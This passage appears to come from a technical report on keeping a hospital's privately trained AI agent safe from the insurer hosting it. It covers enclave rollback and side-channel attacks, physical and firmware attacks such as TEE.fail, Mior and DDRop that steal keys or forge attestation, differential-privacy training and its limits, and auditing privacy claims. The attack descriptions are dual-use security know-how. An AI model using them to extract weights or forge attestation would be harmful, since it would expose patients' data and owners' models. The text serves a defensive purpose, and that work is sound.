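Suppose the hospital allows 10,000 queries a month. The enclave loses its memory when the machine shuts down, so it has to save the count on the insurer's disk. It first encrypts and signs the file with a key that only the same program on the same chip can use, a process called *sealing*. The insurer cannot read the file or change the count, but it can carry out a *rollback* attack by keeping the copy from the start of the month, using all 10,000 queries, and restarting the enclave with the old copy. The enclave accepts the old copy because it is genuine, and starts counting from zero again.

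Wang and Oswald explain that, under the standard threat model for SGX, an attacker who controls the host may launch, pause and destroy enclaves at will. The attacker could also start 20 copies of the agent from the same file and get 200,000 queries without rolling anything back.

One countermeasure is a hardware counter that can only go up. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value in the file. When it restarts, it rejects any file with a value lower than the counter's. The enclave has to raise the counter and save its state before it answers a query. Otherwise, the insurer could cut the power after each answer, before the enclave recorded the query. Since writing to permanent memory is slow and wears it out, the enclave might reserve 100 queries with each save. An honest insurer would then lose up to 100 queries in a crash.

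Alternatively, the hospital can keep the count on its own server, which the insurer can't access. The agent requests permission from that server to answer the next 1,000 queries, then works offline until it has answered them.

The simplest method is to save no count of queries. Each key has a fixed quota, and any restart requires a new attestation and a new key, so the hospital decides whether to grant more queries. The key service must also refuse to start duplicates. In *ENCLAVEX*, the service records which virtual machine it has already approved so that only one instance can run. The hospital should run this service, because an insurer that hosted it could try to roll back the service's records instead.

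All these methods assume that the insurer cannot make a running enclave read old data from its memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with brief access to the machine can. Current server enclaves encrypt their memory but do not check its *freshness*, meaning whether each value is the latest one written. A small device dropped writes to memory, so the processor read old data as if it were current. A query counter in memory would keep its old value if its update were dropped, though the paper did not demonstrate an attack on one. A malicious hypervisor can cause a related problem without any device. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a setting that makes the chip's security processor read stale data, which can cause a virtual machine to lose recent updates.

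### Designs that shield only some layers

Earlier enclaves had little memory and could not protect a GPU, so some designers put only part of the model inside. An unprotected GPU held the rest and did most of the calculation. Splitting the model this way is risky when the originator built it from a published one. The host can read the exposed layers, take the missing ones from the published model, and train the combination on the agent's answers until it behaves like the agent's model. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) cites the TEESlice analysis, which found that such splits are inherently vulnerable when the attacker has this kind of public information.

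The exposed layers also carry traces of the training data. Rashid and colleagues found that phone numbers and prescriptions left the strongest traces in the last few layers of GPT-2, which is a reason to shield those layers, but ordinary sentences affected every layer.

Other designs scramble the weights before giving them to the GPU. The enclave picks a secret rearrangement *R*, gives the GPU *WR* instead of *W*, and reverses the rearrangement in the results. If *W* is public, the host can compare it with *WR* and work out *R*. Fine-tuning changes *W* a little, but often not enough to prevent this. Suppose the published weights have the columns (2, 7), (5, 1) and (9, 4), and the host sees (9.1, 4.0), (2.0, 7.2) and (5.1, 0.9). It can easily match each column to its original. The small differences are the changes from training on the hospital's records.

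Belikov and Fedotov's own method, GELO, scrambles the data passing through the model. For each batch of intermediate values *H*, the enclave picks a new random matrix *A* and sends *AH* to the GPU. The GPU multiplies it by the weights, and the enclave removes *A*:

*A*⁻¹(*AHW*) = *HW*

GELO added 20–30% to the computation for Llama 2 7B in a test that left out most of the time needed to move data between machines. It protects the user's prompt but would not protect the hospital's weights, because the GPU still holds *W*. The hospital might adapt GELO by leaving a published model unchanged on the GPU and keeping a private adapter in the enclave. But GELO is designed for a host that watches the computation without tampering with it, and nobody has shown that this variant would protect an adapter. GPUs with full protection are a better choice where they are available, because they reduce performance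 by only 1–3%.

### Side channels

Encryption hides the contents of an enclave's memory, but the host can still schedule the enclave, interrupt it, and measure its timing and power use. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines similar signals on the path between a protected virtual machine and its GPU. *TDXRay* (2026) reports that most deployments exclude such processor side channels from their threat model. Application developers then have to deal with these leaks, but lack practical tools even to measure them.

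Many side channels reveal the agent's inputs, which doesn't matter to the hospital because the insurer supplied those inputs. For example, a language model looks up each word in a table, and the location it reads depends on the word. Timing reveals less about the weights, because a typical layer multiplies by all of its weights in the same order whatever their values are.

Power use and radio emissions do depend on the values. *Kraken* (2026) presents attacks that recover weights from the electromagnetic signals of GPUs and other chips, and shows that a consumer graphics card running a language model leaks a signal that can be detected at a distance. It also notes that an attacker who knows the base model needs to recover only the adapter, which can be less than 1% of the weights.

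Recovering even that share takes a long time. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power use is harder than people think. It describes an attack on a small image classifier, using simulated measurements, that recovers one weight at a time, layer by layer. An attacker who works this way needs the earlier layers to calculate the next layer's inputs, so early mistakes can spoil later results. NVIDIA also disables detailed timing and profiling tools in its protected mode to limit leaks of this kind.

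Stealing the key to the encrypted model file is much easier than stealing the weights, because the key has perhaps 256 bits, while a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion. The insurer already has the file, so it could use the key to decrypt it. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK, which recovers bytes of encryption keys from protected virtual machines by repeating short stretches of their code and reading the processor's built-in power meter. AMD responded that the researchers had found another way to use known weaknesses, and that SEV-SNP has a setting to deal with the power meter.

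### How TEE.fail reads encrypted memory

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on the enclaves of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster: TEE.fail*, placed a device between a server's processor and one of its memory modules to record the encrypted data passing between them. They did not break the encryption. They used the fact that it is *deterministic*:

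*C* = *E*ₖ(*address*, *content*)

Here *k* is the processor's secret key. The formula includes nothing random, so writing the same content to the same address always produces the same ciphertext *C*.

Suppose one block of memory holds only an urgency level from 1 to 5. The insurer cannot decrypt the block, but it can submit five patients whose urgency is obvious, one for each level, and record the ciphertexts. With this five-entry dictionary, it can read every later value in that block. The method fails on long, random content, such as a stored 128-bit key, because the same content never comes up twice.

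A key is at risk when a program uses it. Signing software typically processes a long key a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose which entry to read from a small table. Chuang and colleagues could tell which entry the program read each time by recognising the entries in their encrypted form. They recovered one of Intel's attestation keys from a single signature.

Older versions of SGX had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel's newer design covers up to a terabyte but gives up protection against repeated and replayed data. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix this on current processors with a software update.

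With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a report stating that any machine is a genuine, fully updated Intel enclave. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attackers could also present a valid report from another GPU. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications this way, one of them an interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. The hospital's key service would accept such a pair of reports and send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, where the insurer could read every weight.

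The attack requires physical access to the memory and control of the operating system kernel. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier estimates. An attacker with a key from one machine can forge reports for other machines they never opened.

### When the host owns the machine

Intel and AMD do not regard TEE.fail as a flaw to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. In a separate note, Intel (2025) says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. However, AMD did issue updates for another physical attack it considered out of scope, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary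 Code Execution*.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. His objection applies fully if the insurer runs the agent in its own server room. The insurer can open the case, replace the operating system and work undisturbed for months, and the chip makers have never promised to prevent this kind of attack. An enclave on that machine protects the hospital from a careless administrator or an intruder on the network, but not from a determined insurer.

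The hospital is safer if the insurer rents the server from a cloud company, because the insurer's staff then cannot reach the memory modules. The hospital must still trust the cloud company not to attack the enclave or let the insurer do so. Intel advises enclave users to find out who physically controls the machine, and says that platform owners can prove which machines are theirs by identifying their certificates. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or sending secrets only to a list of approved processors. Such a list would stop a host from using a key stolen from another machine.

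A robot or a phone cannot stay in a guarded building. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a design for small devices in which the weights stay encrypted in shared memory and the chip decrypts them only inside its AI accelerator. The chip clears the accelerator before another program can use it. Someone who tapped or copied the memory would get only ciphertext, but the owner could still measure the chip's power use and emissions.

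### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Several newer attacks need no access to the inside of the machine. Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, uses the firmware that starts a server. As Tom's Hardware explains, AMD's threat model already treats this firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it. Malicious firmware could leave part of the chip's memory routing unlocked, letting the host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD released updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025.

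In November 2026, researchers published Mior, an attack on AMD's processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that it interferes with the table in which the chip records who owns each page of memory. The researchers used a graphics card they controlled to make the chip's start-up checks pass while part of the real table stayed empty. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, which then passed attestation. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, the firmware and an attached device. The researchers' own page, *Mior* (2026), calls it a software-only attack.

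The researchers tested Mior on one recent processor and think two older generations may be affected. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August but planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers only in December. Server makers then have to pass that update on. The hospital can wait for the update before releasing a key, or release the key sooner and accept the risk.

*SKYFALL*, published in the same week, describes an attack that lets privileged software recover the state of protected virtual machines on AMD processors. The host deliberately makes a protected machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache, the processor's fast internal memory. The host can then read that data through a timing flaw. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose software they had changed to pause at the right moment. They say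 a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared. AMD lists a microcode fix, also dated 12 August, and planned the platform firmware for November.

DDRop requires physical access as well as control of the software. On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave a malicious virtual machine control over protected memory, switched a victim into debugging mode and copied its contents. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation showed no change. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers could read a victim's memory only in Intel's default mode. In the stronger optional mode, they could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had started themselves. This is just as bad for the hospital, because the insurer could start such a machine and ask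 for the key.

### Keys, weights and training data

The published attacks differ in what they took and whether an enclave was protecting it.

| What the attackers obtained | From enclaves | From hardware without enclave protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | TEE.fail, Skyfall, PowerHooK | GPUBreach |
| Contents of protected memory | Fabricked, Mior, DDRop | Not applicable |
| Model weights | HyperTheft | GPUBreach, Hermes |
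| Training data | None of these attacks | None of these attacks |

HyperTheft, which Unmitigated Risk lists in a timeline of enclave failures, extracted model weights in 2024 by observing patterns in encrypted memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a weaker precedent because it attacked a workstation GPU that had no enclave and had its error correction switched off. The attack read a language model's weights and another program's secret keys from the GPU's memory. The attacker was an ordinary user of the same GPU, with far less power than a host.

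Fabricked, Mior and DDRop targeted the processor's enclave, not the GPU's. An attacker might still be able to steal the agent this way, because the key arrives in the processor's memory and the weights pass through that memory on their way to the GPU.

Nobody took training data directly, which is unsurprising because the enclave holds the weights trained on the hospital's records but not the records themselves. An attacker would first have to steal the weights and then reconstruct records from them or test whether particular patients were in the training data. Lin and colleagues leave that test, called membership inference, on stolen weights to future work. But the white-box attacks on training data work on any copy of the weights, so a host that obtains one can run them on its own computers without further access to the enclave.

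## Training the agent with differential privacy

Encryption and enclaves aim to keep the weights away from the host. *Differential privacy* instead limits what the weights can reveal, so the originator can hand them over. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed it in 2006 for publishing statistics about databases, and researchers later adapted it to machine learning.

### The definition

Let *D* be the hospital's training data, and let *D′* be the same data with one record added or removed. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

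Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding a patient's record to the training data makes the trained model at most 1.105 times as likely to fall in any given set of models. The insurer would therefore reach any given conclusion about her from the agent with almost the same probability if she had kept her record out.

The term δ allows rare but potentially serious exceptions. A method that only published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 100,000 records and δ = 1/100,000, it would expose one patient on average, so originators should choose a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

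The probabilities come from randomness in training, which the method requires. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) points out that if training on the same data always produced the same model, an attacker who knew every other record could test whether a particular record was used by training one model with it and one without it, and seeing which matched the agent's model.

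### Clipping and noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes ordinary gradient descent in two places. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, set out the calculation, which repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of records and compute the gradient *g* of each record separately.
2. *Clip* each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by replacing *g* with *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).
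3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

If *C* = 1, clipping leaves a routine patient's gradient of length 0.8 unchanged but shrinks a very unusual patient's gradient from length 20 to length 1. No record can then shift the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Clipping therefore has the most effect on unusual records, which models tend to memorise, but the agent may also have the most to learn from them.

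Each step reveals a little more, so the originator has to keep a running total and stop before it passes the chosen limit. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give a rough formula for the total after *T* steps, when each batch includes each record with probability *q*:

ε ≈ *q*√(*T* log(1/δ)) / σ

Doubling the noise halves ε, and taking four times as many steps doubles it. Developers use software to calculate tighter figures.

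Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, shows how much choosing batches at random helps privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.61*C*, less than the largest change that one training sequence could make to a step. But each batch held about 518,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so any one sequence was used in about four of the 100,000 steps, and an attacker does not know which ones.

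Large batches also reduce the effect of the noise, because the method adds the same amount to the sum of the gradients however many there are. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy. A hospital with 100,000 records has too little data for very large batches, so it will usually lose more accuracy than Google does at the same ε.

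### Why later processing does not weaken the guarantee

Once training is over, nothing the host does with the weights can increase ε or δ. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this *post-processing* property formally. To prove it, suppose the insurer runs any analysis it likes on the agent, ending in "yes, she was a patient" or "no", and *S* is the set of all models for which the analysis ends in "yes". The definition covers every *S*, so if the probability of a "yes" is *p* without her record, including her record can raise it to at most *e*^ε*p* + δ.

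The guarantee holds against a host with the weights, unlimited queries and unlimited computing power, even if the insurer already has every other record. It also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not rely on a mathematical problem that a quantum computer might solve, or on a chip that the host could open.

Standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. The hospital can therefore release intermediate copies from one training run without further loss of privacy. Training again on the same records does lose more privacy, because each run reveals something new. Two separately trained models with ε = 2 can together change the odds by a factor of *e*⁴.

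If the hospital tunes the finished agent on the same notes without adding noise, the differential privacy guarantee no longer covers those notes. The noise must stay secret, because a host that learned the random-number generator's starting value could recreate the noise and subtract it.

### How certain an attacker can become

When δ = 0, the definition puts an exact ceiling on membership inference. By Bayes' rule, seeing the agent can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most *e*^ε. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore reach a certainty of at most

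*e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

The last column below is for an insurer that tests 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are in the hospital's data.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 75% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy formally guarantees almost no protection against membership inference. The guarantee only sets an upper bound on an attacker's success, though, and a real attacker may be far less successful than it allows.

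Researchers compare attacks by their true-positive and false-positive rates. The same inequality limits an attack's true-positive rate to *e*^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% and ε = 2, the limit is about 0.07%. LiRA, the attack that compares models trained with and without a record, reached 7.59% on image classifiers trained without differential privacy. With ε = 8, the limit would be about 30%, so the guarantee would not rule out LiRA's result.

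### What this means for reconstruction

Balle and colleagues measure the difficulty of reconstruction by κ, the probability that the attacker's best guess would succeed without seeing the model. If the originator had left the record out, the model could not improve on that guess. Including the record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so when δ = 0,

probability of reconstruction ≤ κ*e*^ε

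If the secret is a random eight-digit number, κ is one in 100 million, and even ε = 8 keeps the attacker's chance below one in 33,000. For a four-digit number, the limit on that chance at ε = 8 is 30%.

A whole record can be far harder to guess. Suppose a visit is coded as 200 numbers, scaled so that the record lies in a 200-dimensional ball of radius 1. An attacker who knows only this, and counts any guess within a distance of 0.5 as a success, has κ = 0.5²⁰⁰. Even with ε = 100, the attacker's chance of success is less than one in 10¹⁶. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that, for such an attacker, this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions *d* as long as ε grows more slowly than *d*.

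The insurer knows much more than this. If it has the whole claim and needs only to find out which of ten equally likely diagnoses the doctor recorded, κ is 10%. The limit is then 74% at ε = 2, and there is no limit at ε = 8. A large ε can therefore stop the insurer from recovering an unknown patient's record but not from filling in a gap in a known one. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) similarly argues that a figure for reconstruction success means little without the attacker's baseline.

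Experiments support the distinction. Without differential privacy, Iurada and colleagues recovered all 100 training photographs from one model's weights. Balle and colleagues tested an attacker who had every training record except one and trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's weights. On handwritten digits, even a large ε defeated the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. At strict settings, the attack still produced realistic but incorrect digits.

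Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker the noisy gradient from every step as well. Their first attack began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They then made the task easier by giving the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was the real record. They also calculated a tighter limit on the attacker's success than κ*e*^ε, which exceeds 100% at ε = 4. For one training set-up at ε = 4, the new limit was about 20% when each batch held 1% of the data and about 35% when it held 99%. Actual attacks succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

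The value of ε alone therefore does not determine the risk of reconstruction. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods of translating privacy parameters into such risks are too pessimistic and inconsistent with one another. They derive the same form of limit for all three risks. Tighter limits let an originator add less noise for the same protection.

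A larger ε can make the model much more accurate. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 61.9% accurate at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without differential privacy. A photo-sharing service whose membership is public might reasonably choose ε = 10. A hospital that trains only on patients with one disease has to hide whose records it used, so it needs a much smaller ε.

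### Facts about the whole dataset

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, so it does not hide what many records have in common. Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's 100,000 patients have HIV. Adding or removing one patient changes that count by at most one. The hospital could satisfy the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0 by publishing the count with random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution and averaging one patient in size. The insurer might then see a count of 2,001 and learn almost exactly what share of the patients have HIV.

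A robot's training environment is exposed in the same way. If thousands of recorded journeys go around the same wall, the robot will still take that detour after one journey is removed from the training data. To protect the floor plan, the hospital would have to train the robot in many buildings and treat everything from one building as a single record.

Other definitions cover such secrets directly. Balle and colleagues mention *Pufferfish privacy*, which describes the attacker's knowledge of the whole dataset as a probability distribution and can allow for links between records. The originator lists pairs of statements that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as *s*₁, "5% of the patients have HIV", and *s*₂, "10% have HIV". For every distribution the originator considers plausible, the method must satisfy

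Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S* | *s*₁] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S* | *s*₂]

and the same with *s*₁ and *s*₂ exchanged.

This guarantee requires much more noise. Among 100,000 patients, those two shares are 5,000 and 10,000 people. To hide the difference in a published count at ε = 1, the hospital would need noise averaging 5,000 patients, which would make the count useless. The same problem arises in training an agent whenever the secret affects what the agent should learn, as when lung disease in a mining town makes a cough more urgent. The guarantee also covers only the secrets that the originator listed and the distributions it considered. For most originators, balancing the data before training will be more practical.

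### Repeated and related records

Protection weakens quickly when one person has several records. Removing five records one at a time can change the probabilities by a factor of *e*^ε at each step. At ε = 2, the combined factor is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and an attacker who starts from even odds could in principle become 99.995% certain. The allowance for exceptions, δ, also grows to about 3,400 times its original value.

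For the patient who visited 40 times, the factor would be *e*⁸⁰, which provides no protection. Related records also weaken the protection. If a woman's sister and mother were also patients, their notes may mention her inherited disease, and removing her own record would leave that information in the data.

To protect patients with repeated records, the hospital can change the unit of protection from a visit to a patient, which means it has to define *D′* as the data without that patient. It combines all of a patient's visits into one gradient before clipping it, so that 40 visits have no more influence than one. Because there are fewer patients than visits, the noise affects accuracy more. This would still not hide what relatives' records reveal about a patient.

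In VaultGemma the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents could appear in the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. At ε = 2, the factor for seven copies of a sequence is *e*¹⁴, about 1.2 million.

Sinha and McKenna explain that, in practice, the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many. This is useful for general knowledge, but it may not protect a person whose address appears on 50 web pages. Hospitals can usually tell which data belongs to whom, and Sinha and McKenna say that in such cases it would be better to protect each user's data as a whole than each sequence separately.

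### Data outside the private training run

Many originators start from a published model and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns that this can give a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning does not erase personal details that the model memorised earlier. If the hospital first trained a model on its 2024 notes without differential privacy and then fine-tuned it privately on its 2025 notes, the 2024 patients would be as exposed as they were before the fine-tuning.

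Overlap between the fine-tuning data and the earlier training data is harder to notice. If a record is in both, perhaps because someone had posted it online, it can affect the weights during both stages of training, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning.

Choices made before or around training can also reveal information about the training data. For example, a developer might try 20 ordinary training runs on the private data and use the best settings for the differentially private run. Those settings depend on the records, but the reported ε would not account for that dependence.

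### Language models trained this way

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2 27B, with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In the standard extraction test, the Gemma model trained with differential privacy was prompted with 50-token prefixes from about a million training passages. It produced no exact copies and no near-copies, defined as differing by up to 10%. The earlier and later Gemma models in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, had each memorised a detectable amount. The test supplements the privacy proof and is most informative about repeated documents, for which the proof guarantees little.

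The loss of ability was large. These are percentage scores on four standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Differential privacy does not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. The largest drop is on TriviaQA, which fits the theory, since many trivia answers appear in few documents.

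In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a privately trained model tends to state false facts in place of those it failed to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles and checked each claim against the originals. On AI topics that were new to the model, Wikipedia supported 32.9% of its claims before any fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 33.8% and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and ε = 8. The drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these topics, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims at that setting. VaultGemma also wrote less accurate articles than the ordinary Gemma models.

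This seems to happen because noise flattens the model's predictions, which moves probability from the right word to wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues also planted facts at different frequencies and found that a private model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times. At stricter privacy settings, it did not learn the facts even when they appeared much more often. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, did not reveal the problem, since the private models often scored better on it but were less factually accurate. The hospital should therefore check what its agent says about treatments and doses rather than rely on a good average score.

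Smaller models for a narrow task can do much better. Daly and colleagues tested a private English model for Google's keyboard on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. They measured privacy loss by *zCDP*, a related measure for which smaller values also mean stronger privacy. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, while typing speed and the rate of corrections stayed about the same. By the standard conversion, these values equal an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 respectively, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

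Here the privacy guarantee covers everything one device contributes. Balle and colleagues also give a limit on reconstruction under zCDP. If an attacker's best blind guess at a device's data has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the attacker's chance of reconstructing that data is at most about one in 4,900 with the old model and one in 39,000 with the new one.

Much of the improvement came from scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. The new one collects encrypted data first and then spreads each device's contributions evenly over the training run. After 5,000 rounds, each device had taken part at most three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. To meet one privacy target, the new system needed a noise multiplier σ of 5.16, where the old one would have needed 9.54. So far, Google has used the new system only for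 models with up to 10 million weights.

Tools for private fine-tuning are also available. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk at a USENIX conference, presented a complete workflow for Gemma models that uses JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma. For an originator like the hospital, fine-tuning is more realistic than training a language model from scratch.

### Auditing a claim of privacy

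A stated ε holds only if the training program implements differential privacy correctly. Ge and colleagues cite research that found one component of Apple's system for collecting data with differential privacy running with the protection switched off. A trainer might reuse the same noise or forget to clip some gradients. The trainer also has a motive to cheat, because less noise gives a better model.

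An auditor can test a claim by attacking the model. Since the true-positive rate (TPR) can be at most *e*^ε times the false-positive rate (FPR), plus δ, a measured attack gives a minimum for the real ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

LiRA's true-positive rate of 7.59% at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would imply an ε of at least 6.6. If a trainer had claimed ε = 2 for that model, the auditor would have caught a false claim or a bug, provided enough tests supported the two rates.

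The test cannot confirm a privacy claim, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. It also needs many trials. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a planted record and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies all 2,000 correctly. At 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 5.8 and cannot distinguish ε = 6 from no privacy at all.

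Auditors can learn more from each trial if they control more of the training. Balle and colleagues cite work in which the audit's minimum estimate of ε came closer to the claimed value when the initial weights were less random. Their own reconstruction attack failed when the attacker did not know the initial weights. An audit of only the finished agent may therefore understate what a better-informed attacker could learn.

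### Whether attestation can prove private training

A secure enclave can provide a different kind of evidence by running the training program and signing a statement that links the program to the finished weights. The hospital now controls the machine, and its patients or a regulator have to decide whether to trust the result.

Before a phone uploads encrypted data to Google's keyboard system, it checks a public log of the programs allowed to process that data. The key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave running one of those programs. Outsiders can read the code and check how it adds noise. Daly and colleagues say this lets outsiders verify a keyboard model's privacy guarantee for the first time.

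Training a large model requires GPUs, many of which have no enclave. Ge and colleagues therefore combine an enclave on the CPU with unprotected GPUs. The GPUs compute and clip the gradients. The enclave chooses the random numbers, adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes some of the GPUs' results to check them.

| Method of proving that training was private | Extra cost compared with ordinary private training |
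|---|---|
| Enclave checks some of the GPUs' work | 4.4–14.9% more time |
| Whole language-model training run in a processor enclave | 8.0 to 9.2 times as long |
| Zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals no data | Over 1,000 times, even for a model with 10 million weights |

If the enclave checks only a sample of the training steps, a dishonest trainer could escape detection. The trainer could train a second model without noise and send the enclave false gradients that steer the official model towards it. If the enclave checked 5% of steps at random, it would catch a trainer who cheated in 50 steps 92% of the time, but one who cheated in ten steps only 40% of the time.

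In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, cheating in fewer than 50 steps improved the model little or not at all, and membership inference worked no better than before. They do not claim this for every possible attack. GPUs and CPUs also round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave has to accept small discrepancies, and a trainer can hide small changes among them. The protocol limits the total discrepancy. The certificate is good evidence of private training, but weaker evidence than running every step inside an enclave would give. On NVIDIA's newest GPUs, where protection slows training by 10–13%, a trainer can now run every step that way with similar overhead.

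A trusted computer can attest that a program ran on a certain input, or fetched data from a certain source, but not that the data is correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). An enclave could not detect that the hospital had entered one patient under five names. It also could not determine whether the starting model had already been trained on the same records, unless that training had been attested too.

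The program may contain a mistake, and the enclave would still run it. For small programs, software can check a proof that the code releases only what a stated policy allows. *Assume but Verify* (Murray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) describes such a proof for code that fits a simple linear model by private gradient descent. The proof also shows that the code's running time does not depend on the secret data. It assumes that the libraries and operating system are correct, and a modern training system has far more code to verify.

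A regulator also has to trust the enclave's signature. A dishonest trainer with an attestation key stolen through a physical attack such as TEE.fail could deceive the regulator by signing a certificate that falsely says a run used noise. If the hospital did add the noise, though, an insurer that holds the agent gains nothing from a forged certificate.
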